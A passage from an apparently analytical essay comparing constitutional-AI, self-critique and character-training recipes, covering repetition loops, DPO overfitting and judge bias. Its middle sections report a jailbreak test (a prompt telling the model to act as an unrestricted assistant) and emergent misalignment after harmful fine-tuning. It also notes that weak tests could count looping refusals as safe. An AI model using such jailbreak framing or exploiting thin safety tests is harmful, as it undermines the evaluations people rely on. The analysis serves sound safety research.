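| Loss | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then DPO | DPO with two extra terms, then SFT |
| Filters | Removed undecided pairs | None reported, but worked examples suppressed stock openings | None reported |
| Rounds | One | One | One |
| Size of DPO stage | 5,000 pairs, passes not reported | Three passes, about 12,400 updates | About 6 million tokens, passes not reported |
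| Faults the developers admit | Repetition loops | Critiques that missed harm, and an over-trained sarcastic version | Some "model collapse", not defined or measured |

### What the tests could have missed

Hugging Face tested safety with ten red-teaming prompts. It also tried a jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to act as an assistant with no restrictions. The table shows how many answers out of ten avoided undesirable content. It includes results for a sarcastic version of the model, which the team trained with humorous revisions.

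| Model | Plain prompts | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without revisions, SFT and DPO | 5 | 1 |
| Standard revisions, SFT only | 10 | 5 |
| Standard revisions, SFT and DPO | 10 | 5 |
| Sarcastic revisions, SFT only | 9 | 7 |
| Sarcastic revisions, SFT and DPO | 10 | 9 |

With the standard revisions, DPO made no visible difference to safety, so the supervised stage may have produced most of the safety improvement. But ten safe answers out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about 25%, and a refusal that ended in a loop would still have counted as a success.

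The helpfulness results are also uncertain. Adding 15% of the revision data to UltraChat raised the MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38, and larger shares raised it further. The team says this 15% is about 32,000 examples, but 15% of its 21,300 supervised examples is about 3,200, so the printed number is probably a mistake. In March 2024, a user complained on the *Issues* page for Hugging Face's training code that the Constitutional AI models did not reach the reported MT-Bench scores. This is a reason not to rely on a difference of 0.13 points, though it doesn't prove the scores wrong.

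Maiya and colleagues found that scores on five standard benchmarks changed little, except for a persona trained to mislead people. All five score the probabilities a model gives to fixed answer options, so the model never writes a reply. A model could therefore keep its scores even if it got stuck repeating goodbyes at the end of every conversation.

Maiya and colleagues' coherence test is more informative because it uses generated answers. GLM 4.5 Air judged pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers kept only consistent verdicts. It preferred the finished models to those that had only gone through DPO in 75% to 88% of comparisons. Frequent loops would probably have lowered the finished models' results. However, the test doesn't measure how often loops occurred, and the judge also wrote the chosen answers used in training. They acknowledge that their model-based tests may be biased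 and circular.

They also tested a second turn, where Zhang's model lost most of its points. The original model wrote the first answer, the trained model responded to "Tell me more", and a classifier checked whether that response was in character. Because the trained model didn't write the first answer, this test could not show whether a sign-off by the trained model causes repetition in its next answer.

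### Which differences could explain the outcomes

**A stronger starting model** is a plausible explanation for the stability, although the two stable projects used strong models in different ways. Maiya and colleagues trained finished chat models, which had already learned how to hold conversations and presumably when to stop. Hugging Face trained a base model on revisions written by a finished chat model. The company thinks this explains the higher MT-Bench scores, because the base model picked up some of the chat model's helpfulness. In Zhang's run, a model with only basic instruction training wrote the revisions and then learned from them.

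Finished chat models can still loop, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did on some of the maths problems that Pipis and colleagues gave it. Maiya and colleagues trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on thousands of the models' own texts, and the judge still found their answers more coherent. This weakens Zhang's suggestion that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. However, the models were imitating a personality that an outside model had already taught them, which is easier than finding and correcting their own mistakes.

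Hugging Face's supervised training used mostly ordinary helpful data. If the team used all 21,300 revisions with UltraChat, revisions were about a tenth of the examples. After the Alpaca-GPT4 stage, Zhang's supervised fine-tuning used only revisions. Hugging Face says the added data mainly needs to include enough helpful examples to keep the revisions from harming the model.

Mixing in UltraChat data may protect ordinary conversations better than refusals. UltraChat contains many ways to end a helpful answer, but nearly all the example replies to red-teaming prompts still come from the revisions. If those revisions share a sign-off, the model can learn to use it only after harmful requests. This is consistent with Hugging Face's sarcastic version, which could write in both the sarcastic and the regular style after DPO, probably because the training data contained both. Mixing therefore doesn't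 explain why a model's refusals would end cleanly, unless the revisions did too.

**Cleaner revisions** could explain that. Hugging Face used worked examples to keep stock openings out of its revisions, and it advises that small models in particular need such examples, a good system prompt or post-processing. Zhang reports no worked examples and did not clean the revisions until the 2026 follow-up. This difference has the most direct connection to the loops, because repetition in training data is known to cause repetition in output. However, Hugging Face removed phrases at the start of answers and doesn't report how its revisions ended.

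Maiya and colleagues faced a similar problem with their self-generated texts. Each of the ten prompts about the model's character accounts for 1,000 of the 12,000 transcripts, so the model is trained on many answers to the same question. The conversations between two copies of the model had much more varied prose. The researchers say that including them improved the finished models' writing by "reducing the severity of model collapse". They give no comparison of models trained with and without the conversations, and they leave to future work how the amount and diversity of this data affect the results.

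The conversations also needed limits on length. Many with fewer than ten turns lacked the creativity the researchers wanted, while longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to understand. Lengthening an exchange between copies is therefore not a reliable way to get more variety.

**An outside judge** does not explain why the two stable projects avoided loops. Neither had one when it built its preference pairs, and Zhang's model looped despite having one. A judge that picks the less harmful answer may still make a model safer.

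**An added likelihood term** appears only in the character training. It is the same kind of SFT term that Meta used for Llama 3, but its weight is 0.1, half of Meta's. The training also penalised the model for changing its token predictions too much. Maiya and colleagues do not report the log-probabilities of their chosen answers or a run without these two terms, so the terms' effect is unknown.

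Hugging Face trained without such a term, and its chosen answers became far less probable. The same happened in a second run of the recipe, documented in its *mistral-7b-dpo-constitutional-ai*, where the average implicit reward ended at −6.2 for chosen answers and −9.9 for rejected ones. A model can therefore show strong likelihood displacement and still give acceptable answers in a small test, so displacement alone is a poor predictor of loops.

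**Fewer updates** can't explain Hugging Face's result. Its DPO run made about 12,400 updates with 16 pairs each. Zhang would need about 40 passes through the 5,000 pairs to process as many. Hugging Face's run also clearly overfitted: its loss on held-out pairs rose from a low of 0.50 just after the first pass to 0.63 by the end, while the training loss fell to about 0.03. Hugging Face could have stopped after roughly a third of the run.

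The number of updates is a crude measure of how much a model has changed, because the learning rate matters too. Maiya and colleagues also trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, and suggest that this may have limited unwanted changes. The runs may also have differed in their reference models. Zhang's paper describes the reference model as typically a periodically updated copy of the model in training, but doesn't say whether this run updated it. If it did, small shifts could have accumulated as they do over repeated rounds.

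None of these comparisons can isolate a cause. Zhang's run and Hugging Face's differed in the base model, the source of the revisions, the worked examples, the added data, how the pairs were constructed and the amount of training. Any of these could have mattered, alone or in combination. Comparing the runs can only show that a factor was unnecessary or insufficient in a particular run, and even that assumes the stable models were free of loops.

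### The same recipe on different models

Character training shows more clearly how much depends on the model, because Maiya and colleagues used the same procedure on all three. For each model, they ranked about 150 traits by how readily the model adopted them. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training with the "loving" constitution, so the models became more alike in this respect.

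The side effects differed more between the two models. With the same constitution, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, while its score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, rose from 59.5% to 70.0%. Llama's scores on both tests fell by one percentage point or less.

A follow-up experiment in 2026 found a larger difference between Llama and Qwen. The researchers fine-tuned each published persona on a narrow set of harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the models' answers to general questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer answers.

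| Persona before the harmful fine-tuning | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 80 | 85.0 |
| Sycophantic | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| Sarcastic | 85.4 | 65.9 |

The sarcastic persona seemed to protect Qwen and make Llama much worse. Llama's worst answers had a fixed sneering style and often opened with "Oh yes" or "Ah yes", whereas many of Qwen's worst answers were hardly sarcastic and expressed harmful views directly. Llama's pattern resembles diversity loss because many answers followed one template, but the researchers did not measure repetition.

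The evidence that personas protect in general is weaker than the evidence for this contrast. On Qwen, 7.0% of answers without a persona scored 30 or below, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% for the eleven personas. With 1,200 answers per model, a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. All eleven comparisons also share one baseline, so if it was high by chance, every persona would look protective.

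The experiment had no control model given the same amount of neutral training, and any extra fine-tuning might make a model harder to change afterwards, regardless of which constitution is used. The researchers have since planned a control with bland principles, such as reading the user's message before responding. Their tests of Llama covered fewer datasets. The single judge may also misread irony, though it scored sarcastic Qwen well.

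Hugging Face changed two revision instructions to ask for humour, and the resulting answers opened with phrases like "Well, buddy" and "Whoa, there, partner". The team found the model over-trained and too snarky after DPO and recommended the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The DPO version had the best safety results in the team's test, so choosing by safety score alone would have selected the model with the worse style.

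One possible reason is that sarcasm has conspicuous stock phrases. If these appear in most revisions and hardly any drafts, DPO can widen the margin by making them more common, as it did with section headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. This would explain Hugging Face's result, but it can't fully explain the difference between Llama and Qwen, which went through the same character training. A recipe that works for one trait on one model therefore needs to be tested again when the trait or the model changes.

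### Choosing between the model's own critic and an outside one

A second critic helps most when it notices faults that the first one misses. Suppose the model's own critic misses a share a of the faults and an outside critic misses a share b. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=ab+\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With invented values of 40% for a and 30% for b, independent critics would together miss 12%. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 23%. If every fault that the outside critic misses also escapes the model's own critic, the combined figure is 30%, and the model's own critic adds nothing.

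A second critic also adds false alarms. If each critic wrongly flags 10% of good answers and their errors are independent, the two together will flag 19%. Each false alarm leads to an unnecessary revision, so the extra faults detected have to outweigh these revisions.

Independence and reliability don't always go together. A small model from another developer may make different mistakes from the model in training, but too many of them. A larger model from the same family may be more accurate but still have the same stylistic preferences as the model in training. Song's software reviews could not separate the benefits of independence from those of reliability.

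A strong outside critic has preferences of its own, such as GPT-4 Turbo's for emojis or GLM-5.3-Flash's for short answers in Qian's experiment. The risk of bias grows when one model has several jobs. In the character training, GLM 4.5 Air wrote the chosen answers, judged coherence and identified which traits the models expressed. If it favours a certain style of warmth or wit, it could teach that style and then reward it in the tests. The three models might also have grown more similar partly because they shared a teacher, although they also shared a constitution.

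Cost depends on which steps use the outside model. Zhang's 2025 run needed about 6,000 verdicts from GPT-4o. Asking for each verdict twice, with the answers in both orders, would have doubled that. Using an outside critic for all 11,000 drafts would have added 11,000 calls, and outside revisions would have added 11,000 more. For a small project, it may be better to spend this money first on checking a sample of the model's own critiques to find out how often they are wrong.

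When a rule can define a fault, checking for it with a program avoids some of these problems. A script that counts repeated sentences doesn't share the model's blind spots, takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. But it enforces only its own rule, so if it rejects four copies of a sentence, three copies will pass. If the pairing rule favours the shortest clean answer, a model may stop reasoning, as the byte-level model did. The script also can't tell whether a polite refusal contains dangerous instructions. Counting is therefore best for checking endings and loops, while judgments about harm still need a capable model or a person.

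Each of these outside checks makes the process less self-supervised, and all three projects already relied on other models. Maiya and colleagues call their DPO stage distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Outside help is a sensible way to build a usable model. But if an outside model cleans the text and chooses the winners, as in Zhang's 2026 follow-up, a better Llama shows that a small model can learn from that help, not that it can improve through its own criticism.
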